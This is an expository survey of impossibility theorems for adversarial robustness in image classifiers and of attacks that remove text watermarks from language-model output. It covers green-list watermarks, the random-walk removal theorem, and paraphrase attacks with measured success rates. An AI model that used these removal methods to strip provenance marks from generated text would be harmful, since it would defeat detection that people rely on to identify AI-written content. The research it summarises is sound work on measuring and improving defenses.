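Suppose a classifier's inputs are points on an ordinary globe, and its errors fill a cap around the North Pole with 1% of the surface. To cover half of all inputs, the cap would have to extend 78 degrees further south, which is about 8,700 kilometres on Earth. But as the number of dimensions rises, more of a sphere's surface lies in a thin band around the equator. A cap with 1% of the surface then ends very near the equator and needs to grow only a little to cover half the sphere.

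Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality makes this exact. Take any set that covers at least half of a sphere and add every point within a distance ε of it. The enlarged set is at least as big as the one you would get by starting from a half-sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, combine this with a formula for the half-sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, measuring distance along the surface,

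share of points within ε of the half-sphere ≥ 1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε² / 2)

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so n = 3,072. With ε = 0.052, the exponential is about 0.016, and the formula gives 99.01%. More than 99% of this sphere therefore lies within 0.052 of any set that covers half of it.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses a proof by contradiction to extend the argument to error regions much smaller than half the sphere, such as one covering 1% of its surface. Suppose that no more than half of the sphere lay within 0.052 of an error. The points farther than 0.052 from every error would then cover at least half, so by the inequality more than 99% of the sphere would lie within 0.052 of one of them. Since errors cover 1% of the sphere, at least one error would be among that 99%, which is impossible because those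 points are all farther than 0.052 from any error. More than half of the sphere therefore lies within 0.052 of an error, and applying the inequality again to that half shows that 99% lies within 0.104.

These distances are short compared with the typical distance between two random points on the sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives that distance as about √2, or 1.41. On a globe the size of Earth, 0.052 would be about 330 kilometres. The argument also works for an error region of any shape, and so for any classifier.

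A CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28. A change of 0.052 times that length is about 1.4, compared with a common Euclidean budget of 0.5. If such images were spread evenly over a sphere, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could raise any classifier's error rate from 5% to at least 26%. This would seriously limit defenses but still allow robust accuracy of up to 74%.

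### The theorems of 2018

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper better known by its earlier title *Adversarial Spheres*, studied an artificial task. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which. For any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, they proved that

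average distance to the nearest error ≤ (a constant) × Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share p of the area to its left. For an accuracy of 99%, it is 2.33. With a constant of about 1, which fits the paper's simulations, the limit in 3,072 dimensions is 0.042.

A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no mistakes on 20 million new points, yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Networks of three very different designs came close to the largest average distance to an error that is theoretically possible at their error rates, so on this task a better architecture would not have helped unless it also made fewer mistakes.

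However, a classifier can solve this task perfectly by measuring each point's distance from the centre, and one of the networks learned to do so when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* also describes a method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. Gilmer and colleagues accordingly concluded that robustness would require better accuracy, and did not claim that it was impossible.

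Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, dropped the condition that the classifier makes mistakes. They assumed that images come from a generative model, a function that turns a list of d random Gaussian numbers into a picture. They also assumed that the function is smooth, so that a small change in the numbers produces a small change in the picture. If it stretches distances by at most a factor L, and no class contains more than half of the images, then

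share of images whose label a change of size η can flip ≥ 1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η² / 2L²)

A change of size 2L is enough to alter the classification of 83% of images. After suitable scaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so 2L is a small change when d is large and L is not. The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because any boundary between classes divides the Gaussian space, and most of the space lies close to that boundary.

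Shafahi and colleagues treated images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the images fill the cube evenly and grows as they concentrate in smaller regions. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%, even though opposite corners of the 3,072-dimensional cube are about 55 apart.

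The theorem by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody is the most general because it applies to any concentrated space. Their examples include Gaussian data, the cube, strings of independent random bits and shuffled lists. Most of these proofs are nonconstructive. For inputs with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's polynomial-time attack to classifiers whose initial error rate is very low.

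### Which came first

Two groups, led by Szegedy and Biggio, demonstrated adversarial examples in 2013. Shafahi and colleagues recount how later defenses failed. Training a model on the output of a simple one-step attack did not protect it against attacks with several steps. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another, in the year it was published. They also broke filters meant to clean up altered images. Early in 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defeated most of a group of defenses that a leading conference had just accepted.

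The theorists knew this history and wrote in response to it. Shafahi and colleagues give "the lack of success at generating robust defenses" as the reason for asking their question, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest that geometry could explain why earlier proposals had failed. The theorems therefore came too late to predict those failures. Gilmer and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2018, before *Obfuscated Gradients*, but only by a few weeks, and their theorem concerned points on spheres.

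The theorems came about two years before the thirteen breaks that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues published in 2020, early enough to have predicted them. But the theorems cover every classifier, so they would also have predicted the failure of adversarial training with PGD, one of the few methods that *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) lists as unbroken. Its robust accuracy was modest, but attackers did not reduce it to zero. Many of the broken defenses failed because of specific faults, such as misleading gradients, which have nothing to do with concentration.

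### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

The cube theorem depends heavily on U. Suppose the images of a class are spread evenly over all pictures whose 3,072 numbers each lie between 0.25 and 0.75. They then occupy a fraction 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no information until ε exceeds about 18. An attacker allowed a change of Euclidean length 28 can turn any picture into a grey square, so at distances this large the theorem adds little to simple arithmetic. Real photographs occupy a far smaller part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

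The theorem is weakest for pixel-wise (ℓ∞) budgets, the most common kind. Shafahi and colleagues' formula stays the same, but ε is now a small fraction. At ε = 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the formula gives a negative probability even when U = 1, so it rules out nothing. They derived a tighter version that helps when the classifier assigns only a small part of the cube to some class, as it must with the thousand classes of ImageNet. They also found sets that expand almost as slowly as the theorem allows, so a better proof could not improve it much.

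"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" casts doubt on dimension itself as the cause. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the image's number of dimensions. The paper proves that the Euclidean length of the smallest change that fools every classifier then exactly doubles. The length of the image also doubles, so the task is no harder to defend. In the paper's experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged MNIST digits with nearly the same number of dimensions. The paper attributes the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, and calls the question in its title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

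Human vision provides another reason for doubt. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues is not specific to neural networks, so it would apply equally to a person sorting pictures. If people can be fooled only by large changes, photographs cannot come from a smooth generative model with very many dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, though they note that it rests on a premise about human vision that others have questioned.

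The networks they measured don't conflict with the bound, because it is loose at realistic settings. They trained a generative model with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. The theorem then implied that, for any classifier, a change of at most 10% of an image's length would flip the label of a quarter of the images. An undefended network needed a change of about 0.02%, and an adversarially trained one needed 0.2%. The best defense they tested was thus 50 times below the limit. On pictures of house numbers, the limit was 36% and the best network needed a change of 1.4%.

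Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, formalized the doubt about U. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class sits almost entirely within a region of very small volume, and that robust classifiers do exist if the classes sit in small regions that are far enough apart. They call this confinement to small regions "concentration", but unlike concentration of measure, it can make data easier to defend. Concentration of measure makes data that fill a sphere or a cube hard to defend, because any sizeable set of points is close to all the rest.

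A classifier isn't automatically safe just because its data occupies small regions of the space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider data on a low-dimensional surface inside a high-dimensional space. A classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just beside it, and an attacker can leave the surface in many directions. But this problem comes from what the classifier has learned. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, with dense enough training data, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust.

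### Measuring concentration on real images

Researchers can study empirically whether a dataset is concentrated, without training a classifier. They look for a set of images that makes up a given share of the dataset, such as 5%, and has as few other images as possible close enough for an attacker to move into it. A classifier that was wrong on exactly that set would have an error rate of 5%, and its error rate under attack would be the share of images in the set or within reach of it. If a search finds a set with very few other images within reach, concentration cannot be forcing classifiers to be vulnerable. Failing to find one is inconclusive, because the search may have been poor.

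Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST in the same paper as their theorem. They found a set, containing 1% of the images, that was an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from a random image. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. So the first of the 2018 papers already contained evidence that its theorem didn't carry over to handwritten digits.

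In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a method for estimating concentration that provably approaches the true value as the amount of data and the complexity of the sets increase. For pixel-wise budgets, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They compared this region with the adversarially trained classifiers of Madry and colleagues, matching the ordinary error rates approximately. On CIFAR-10, attacks with ε = 8/255 expanded the region from 14% of the images to 29%, but raised the real classifier's error rate from 13% to 53%. Concentration could therefore account for at most 15 of the 40 percentage points that the classifier lost. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the figures under attack were much closer, at 8.3% for the region and 10.7% for the classifier, and they inferred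 that this classifier was already near the limit.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) undermined that inference. Its method searched among half-spaces, the sets of all points on one side of a flat boundary. An example shows why these work well. If a classifier is wrong on exactly the brightest 5% of pictures, an attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 can change a picture's average brightness by only about 0.03, so few other pictures can cross the threshold. On artificial Gaussian data, for which theory gives a minimum of 84.13%, the method found 84.18%, while the earlier method found nothing better than 100%.

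The table gives both studies' estimates of the lowest possible error rate under attack for a classifier with the ordinary error rate in the third column.

| Dataset | Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary error rate, about | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
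| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, concentration thus lowers a classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point. It still allows robust accuracy of 93.7%, and the true limit may be slightly higher. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), similarly describes the sphere theorems as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

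However, the hypothetical classifiers behind these numbers are odd because, as Zhang and Evans point out, the search ignores the labels. If the data form two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, the set that grows least lies on the far side of one cluster, away from the boundary between them. A classifier that made its errors there would get the easiest cases wrong and the ambiguous ones right, and no sensible training method would produce it.

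Zhang and Evans therefore required the error region to contain ambiguous images. They measured ambiguity with a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label)

An image that everyone labels correctly has an uncertainty score of 0. If the official label is "cat" and 60% of people say cat while 40% say dog, the image scores 0.8. A score above 1 suggests that the official label is wrong. The images that the best classifiers get wrong have much higher uncertainty than randomly chosen images. When Zhang and Evans required their hypothetical error regions to have similarly high uncertainty, the estimated limits on robustness fell well below the earlier ones. Ambiguous images may therefore explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does. But the new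 limits hold only for classifiers that make the same sort of mistakes as today's, so they can't show that a future defense must fail.

Optimal transport generalizes the grey-square argument and gives a limit that uses the labels and still covers every classifier. To bound the error rate for two classes, it pairs as many images as possible with images of the other class within twice the attacker's budget, because an attacker can make the two images in such a pair identical. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal applied this approach to standard image datasets in 2019. According to Prescott and colleagues, the resulting bound is close to zero for pixel-wise budgets. Images of different classes are too far apart for the bound to rule anything out.

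If the data don't force classifiers to be vulnerable, the cause is probably how networks are built or how they learn. Some theorists now apply the same geometric tools to particular networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) does so for image networks with random weights, and cites related results on small trained networks. Such theorems could explain why undefended networks are fragile, but they don't show whether a different training method would make them robust.

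### A limit on certificates

A narrower impossibility result concerns randomized smoothing, a certified defense. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if one answer wins with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change can alter the result if its Euclidean length is below

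σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The method is much less suited to pixel-wise budgets. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74. To certify the image against every change of that length when p is 99%, the defender needs σ = 1.74/2.33, or about 0.75. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this much noise obscures the picture, and the classifier is unlikely to give the same answer 99% of the time. The problem is worse for larger images, because the length of the change grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

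Blum, Dick, Manoj and Zhang (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that other kinds of noise don't solve the problem, because any noise that yields such a certificate for every underlying classifier must grow at about the same rate in almost every pixel. Unlike the theorems of 2018, this one assumes nothing about how photographs are distributed, so it applies directly to the method people use. But it limits only what smoothing can certify, and the smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. The theorem also doesn't apply to adversarial training or to certificates that use more information about the network.

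### How close classifiers have come to the limits

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 has risen considerably since the theorems appeared. The adversarially trained classifier of Madry and colleagues reached 47% in 2018, and the best classifier in a 2023 comparison by Palumbo and colleagues reached 66.6%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer, Parasyris and Kailkhura (2024) reached about 74% with larger models and more synthetic training data. That is still about 20 points below the 93.7% that concentration is known to permit, so concentration did not limit these classifiers.

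Robust accuracy may reach a different limit first. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments that it would level off at around 90%, however much data and computation went into training. From a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would level off near the same figure, because some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels.

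## Was the removal of text watermarks foreseen?

Attackers can now remove most of the text watermarks that researchers have recently tested, usually by having a language model paraphrase the text. A designer of watermarks had pointed out this attack a year before Zhang and colleagues published their impossibility theorem, and it is simpler than the attack in their proof. Unlike the geometric theorems of 2018, which made wrong assumptions about photographs, the watermark theorem makes assumptions about the attacker's tools. Those tools keep improving, so the theorem could be a poor forecast at first and a good one later.

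### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best-known watermark, KGW, alters these scores. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before picking a token. To test a text, the provider uses the key to find and count its green tokens.

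Suppose that half the vocabulary is green at each step. If the author of a text didn't use the key, about half of its n tokens should be green. The detector measures any excess in standard deviations:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here g is the number of green tokens. A 200-token text with 140 green tokens has a z-score of 5.7, and a score at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 100 million texts. Replacing one word can change its colour and also the colours of the next few words, because their green lists depend on it. A thorough paraphrase changes nearly all of the lists, so the green count falls back towards half of the tokens.

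A watermark also needs a text that could have been worded in many ways. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, calculated how well any watermark can work if it leaves the model's overall output probabilities unchanged:

smallest possible share of marked texts missed = sum over all texts y of max(Q(y) − α, 0)

If a question has ten equally likely answers and the provider accepts a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the detector must miss at least 90% of watermarked answers. With a thousand equally likely answers, the minimum miss rate is zero.

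Zhang and colleagues distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark withstands only a specified set of changes, such as replacing a limited number of words. No attacker with realistic computing power can remove a strong watermark without making the output significantly worse. Their theorem applies only to strong watermarks.

### Which came first

The removal of text watermarks was foreseen almost as soon as anyone proposed them. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, presented a scheme he had developed while working at OpenAI. He expected the signal to survive if people inserted or deleted a few words or rearranged some sentences. But if someone paraphrased the text with another AI, he said, "we're not going to be able to detect that", as quoted in ZME Science's *Can digital watermarks prevent AI generated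 plagiarism*.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the KGW watermark in January 2023. In March, Krishna and colleagues reported that paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text. In May, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proposed a cryptographic watermark that nobody can detect without the key, in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. In the middle of the year, Zhao and colleagues published Unigram, a variant of KGW designed to withstand a bounded number of edits, and Kuditipudi and colleagues published EXP. Several of the designers tested their schemes against paraphrasing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results were mixed because paraphrases often left some passages intact or lowered the quality of the text.

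The theorem appeared in November 2023. For KGW it was mainly an explanation, since paraphrasing had already weakened that watermark. It gave no advance warning for Unigram and EXP, because Zhang and colleagues published their attack on both schemes together with the proof. The theorem can count as a forecast only for schemes that researchers attacked later, such as Google's SynthID and a 2024 scheme called Adaptive.

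Even then, the theorem contradicts only a claim of strong watermarking, which Aaronson had not made. A paraphrase that removes his watermark is outside the threat model he described, so it isn't a break. Adaptive and SIR, which was published a month before the theorem, are better tests of whether removal was foreseen. Both schemes use the meaning of the preceding text to help choose which words to favour, so that the watermark can survive a paraphrase.

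### The theorem

The proof starts from the observation that an attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of a marked text. A student who wants to hand in a machine-written essay can use any unmarked essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each answer y to a prompt x with a quality function Q(x, y) between 0 and 1. They give the attacker two tools, called oracles. The quality oracle returns the score of any answer. The perturbation oracle makes a small random change to an answer, and the change preserves or improves the answer's quality at least a fixed share of the time.

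The attacker changes a few words of the marked text and checks the new version's quality score. If the new version is at least as good as the original, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker undoes the change and tries another. Repeating this many times produces a random walk over the texts that are good enough.

Suppose that a series of small changes can turn any of these texts into any other, and that the walk doesn't cycle through groups of texts in a fixed order. After enough steps, the chance of being at any particular text barely depends on where the walk began. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time.

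The perturbation oracle has no access to the secret key, so after the mixing time the attacker holds a text that is practically independent of the key. A detector flags such a text at no more than its false-positive rate, so any detector that rarely flags human writing will usually miss the attacker's final text.

In the simplest version of the theorem, the probability that the attack succeeds is about

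(1 − ε_pos) / 2

where ε_pos is the false-positive rate. The number of changes the attacker must try is proportional to the mixing time divided by ε_pert, the share of changes that preserve quality. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. The factor of one half arises because this version assumes that the walk mixes well only among texts of at least median quality, and half of the marked texts may fall below that. If the walk also mixes well among weaker texts, the success rate approaches 1 − ε_pos.

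The theorem doesn't specify the mixing time. If it were longer than any computer could run, the theorem would still be true but nobody could carry out the attack.

The attacker can be much weaker than the model that wrote the text. This matters because someone with an equally good unmarked model could just write a new answer. Sato and colleagues had also claimed an impossibility result in 2023, but their attacker has unlimited time and access to the unmarked model.

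### Why the assumptions might become easier to meet

Edelman, Zhang and Barak announced the theorem in a post, *Watermarking in the Sand* (2023), and predicted there that its assumptions would "only become more likely to hold" as AI systems improve. The argument for the quality oracle is that judging a text should be no harder than writing one. If so, any model good enough to write an essay can also judge it, and a better model will be a better judge.

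Zhang and colleagues argue that the perturbation oracle and the watermark both depend on a prompt having many good answers. If a prompt has only one correct answer, the attacker has nothing to change, but there is also no room for a watermark, as in He and colleagues' calculation. This argument has a gap, because the attack also needs a path of small changes between the good answers, which a watermark does not need.

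Zhang and colleagues add a thought experiment about very capable models. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker asks for one that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition that only one text in N satisfies by chance. On average, one answer remains, and a model that finds it has no freedom to hide a watermark. Models in November 2023 couldn't evaluate even simple conditions like this, and the real attack doesn't use the trick.

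Program code may be an exception to the first assumption. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that judging code requires checking how the program behaves when it runs, which is much harder than judging an essay and may be impractical in a realistic attack. But the same paper breaks a common family of code watermarks by obfuscation, which makes a program less readable without changing what it does. An attacker who makes only changes that preserve the program's behaviour does not need a judge.

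### The first tests

Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on news articles of about 200 tokens written by Llama 2 7B, a small language model. A weaker model, T5-XL, replaced short stretches of text. A reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, scored the result, and a grammar checker or GPT-3.5 checked for remaining errors. The table shows average detection scores before and after the attack. The last column shows GPT-4's rating of the attacked text against the original, from −1 (original strongly preferred) to +1 (attacked text strongly preferred).

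| Scheme | z-score before | z-score after | p-value after | GPT-4's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

All three averages ended below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. KGW's average was only just below it, so many individual texts could still have scored above it. But a provider who wanted to avoid false accusations would set a much higher threshold, which would flag far fewer texts.

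The attack needed the quality oracle. When T5-XL wrote 40 articles by itself, GPT-4 rated the Llama article much better every time, so the experiment met the condition that the attacker be weaker than the watermarked model. But the quality scores cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, and no people checked the scores.

### Sandcastles in the Storm

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write texts watermarked with KGW, SIR or Adaptive, then altered the texts with seven tools, whose edits ranged from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents.

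To study mixing, the researchers took two answers to the same prompt and altered one, making up to 1,000 single-word changes or 100 whole-document changes. They then asked a language model which answer the altered text had come from. If the walks had fully mixed, no model could have done better than guessing. Llama 3.1 identified the source in all but 53 of 4,555 tests, GPT-4o resolved 49 of the remaining cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, resolved the last four. These results showed that the walks were still far from their mixing time.

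However, a text can lose its watermark and still be traceable. A paraphrased report about a flood is still about a flood, so a reader can match it with its source even if the excess of green words is gone. The proof uses full mixing because it must cover every possible watermark, but a particular watermark may disappear much sooner. In the paper's own experiments, rewriting one sentence at a time removed SIR's watermark from 75% of texts, although every text rewritten this way in the tracing test remained traceable.

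The results on the quality oracle are more damaging to the attack. Human annotators compared 795 altered texts with their originals, and the researchers checked how well automated judges reproduced their judgments. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 77.4%. It was too expensive for attacks with many steps, so the researchers used a cheaper reward model that scored about 70%. Errors add up over a long walk, because each bad change that the judge accepts becomes the starting point for the next change.

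The attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time, averaged over all tools and schemes. Ten volunteers reviewed up to 20 successful attacks for each combination of tool and scheme, and found that the quality had dropped in about 60% of them. The average success rate was 10.5% when counting only removals that preserved quality. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees a success rate of 49% at the detectors' false-positive rate of about 2.3%. The theorem is correct, so these tools and numbers of steps didn't satisfy its assumptions.

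An attacker would choose the best tool rather than an average one, and the table gives both figures.

| Scheme | Removed, average of seven tools | Removed with quality preserved, average | Removed with quality preserved, best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% | 18% (whole documents) |
| KGW | 24% | 10% | 23% (stretches of six tokens) |
| SIR | 44% | 17% | 49% (single sentences) |

The quality figures are rough because each is based on 20 texts or fewer. Still, even the best tool failed at least half the time.

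Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can connect all good texts. They imagine a prompt that asks for a story, with *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* as two good answers. Turning one into the other by small edits would produce muddled mixtures of both along the way, which a strict judge would reject. They suggest that the attacker either tolerate a temporary drop in quality or make larger changes, but larger changes can be slow. One of their document paraphrasers took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps.

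These experiments refute the claim that the random-walk attack was practical with the tools of early 2025. For designers at that time, the theorem was close to a false alarm. But the experiments provide little evidence about attackers who paraphrase a text once with a capable model. Harel-Canada and colleagues also note that cheap reasoning models might become good enough judges to change the result.

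### What stronger models have changed

More recent tests mostly use plain paraphrasing. Luan and colleagues propose VOW, a watermark similar to KGW that an organisation can check without showing its text to the provider. VOW detects 99.4% of unaltered 200-token texts. When synonyms replace 30% of eligible words, VOW and several other schemes still detect more than 85% of sufficiently long texts.

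Paraphrasing has a much larger effect. After a single rewrite by GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, VOW detected fewer than 10% of marked texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. None of the tested schemes remained reliably detectable. Rewriting with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already available when Zhang and colleagues published their theorem, also reduced VOW's detection rate to below 10%. Some of the ability to remove watermarks is therefore older than the theorem.

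Rewriting by smaller models can also make watermarks much harder to detect. *OpenMarkX* (2025) measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate after rewriting by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. For its two watermarks, one rewrite reduced the detection rate to 25% and 32%, and three successive rewrites to 12% and 17%. An attacker who used the detector to choose the least suspicious of eight versions reduced the rate to 0% and 3%, but the designers assumed attackers would have less access.

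In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing erased all the KGW and Unigram watermarks that the detectors had initially found, and 58 of the 59 SynthID ones. But before paraphrasing, the detectors had found only 17% of the texts marked with Unigram and 20% of those marked with SynthID. Watermarks so close to the detection threshold are easy to erase, so well-tuned versions would probably be less fragile than these results suggest.

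The results of paraphrasing also vary with the tool and the task. *Vaporizer* (2026) also found neural paraphrasing the most effective attack, but reports a trade-off between removing the watermark and staying faithful to the text. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that paraphrasing often produced poor text in preliminary experiments, especially for translations, which leave little freedom of wording.

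Stronger models have made removal easy in practice for ordinary prose, but it's less clear that this confirms the theorem. The theorem assumes an attacker weaker than the watermarked model, whereas Qwen3.5-9B is newer and slightly larger than the Llama 3 8B model whose texts it rewrote. An attacker with such a model could have written a comparable text from scratch. The paraphrasing tests also didn't use a guided random walk, so they don't show whether today's models can judge texts reliably enough to guide one. Luan and colleagues used automated measures to check that the paraphrases kept most of the meaning, which is less demanding than the human review in *Sandcastles in the Storm*.

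The theorem's most distinctive forecast is that even watermarks that survive paraphrasing can be removed. *SAMark* (2026) puts the signal in the meaning of sentences rather than the choice of words, and aims to withstand paraphrasing of whole paragraphs, including changes in sentence order. Aaronson's remark about paraphrasing gives little reason to expect such a scheme to fail, but the theorem does, because it allows the attacker to change the meaning as long as the answer remains equally good.

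### How much editing a watermark can survive

Zhang and colleagues proved that a long enough walk removes any watermark, but not how much of the text has to change. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, found an exact limit for a large class of cryptographic watermarks. Three of them had also worked on the earlier theorem. They treat the watermark as a string of symbols hidden in the output, and the attacker changes each symbol independently of the others. If each symbol can take q values, no detector can reliably recognise the altered string once the attacker changes more than a share

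1 − 1/q

of the symbols. For bits, q is 2 and the limit is one half.

The reason is easiest to see for bits. If an attacker flips each bit with probability 1/2, about half of the bits change, and the result is a random string that retains no information about the original. A detector that flagged this string would also have to flag random strings that never carried a watermark. With q possible values, replacing every symbol with a random one leaves a share 1/q unchanged by chance, on average, which gives the general formula.

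Below the limit, Francati and colleagues construct codes that work. Suppose the hidden string has 10,000 bits and the attacker flips 45% of them. The detector, which knows the original, finds about 5,500 matches. A random string would have about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the excess is ten standard deviations and easy to detect. The string has to be longer as the share of flipped bits approaches one half.

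This result requires no quality oracle and no assumption about mixing. But the limit applies to the hidden bits, and the number of words an attacker must change to flip half of them depends on the scheme. In a scheme that hides one bit in the colour of each word, some bits are wrong even before an attack, because the model sometimes has to choose a red word. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the share of correct bits at a chosen level where the text allows it. If that level is 80%, an attacker who replaces half of the words at random raises the error rate from 20% to 35%, still below the limit. The attacker would have to replace every word to raise it to 50%. This fits the test results, in which scattered synonyms did limited damage and full paraphrases removed nearly everything.

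Francati and colleagues tested the limit on an image watermark designed by Gunn, Zhao and Song. Slightly cropping an image and resizing it flipped about half of the hidden bits and erased the watermark without obviously changing the picture. They contrast this with text, where an attacker usually has to make extensive edits that alter the content.

The Gunn, Zhao and Song watermark uses a pseudorandom code, a form of encryption that Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. The code looks like random bits to anyone without the key. A model can therefore use it in place of the random numbers with which it picks words, and nobody without the key can tell the result from ordinary output. A detector that has the key can still recognise the code after someone has changed a fixed share of it.

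The first such code withstood word replacements and random deletions, but not arbitrary edits. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle than replacements because they shift everything that follows. A later code could handle them, but only in text with far more randomness per word than people or models produce. Realistic text has about one bit per word, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options.

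*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) removed this obstacle with a watermark that provably survives a fixed share of insertions, deletions and replacements, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the secret key. The proof that nobody can notice the watermark without the key relies on a new, unproven conjecture, for which the paper presents some evidence. The guaranteed share of edits is also small. It is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the randomness per word, so halving the randomness makes the share about 128 times smaller.

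The newer proof doesn't contradict the 2023 theorem. Zhang and colleagues' attacker has modest computing power but can rewrite the whole text, while the newer proof's attacker has unlimited computing power but can make only a limited number of edits. The amount of editing therefore matters more than the attacker's computing power. Christ and colleagues claim robustness only to a limited number of edits. They accept that no watermark can withstand every strategy, since a capable attacker can write an unmarked answer without help.

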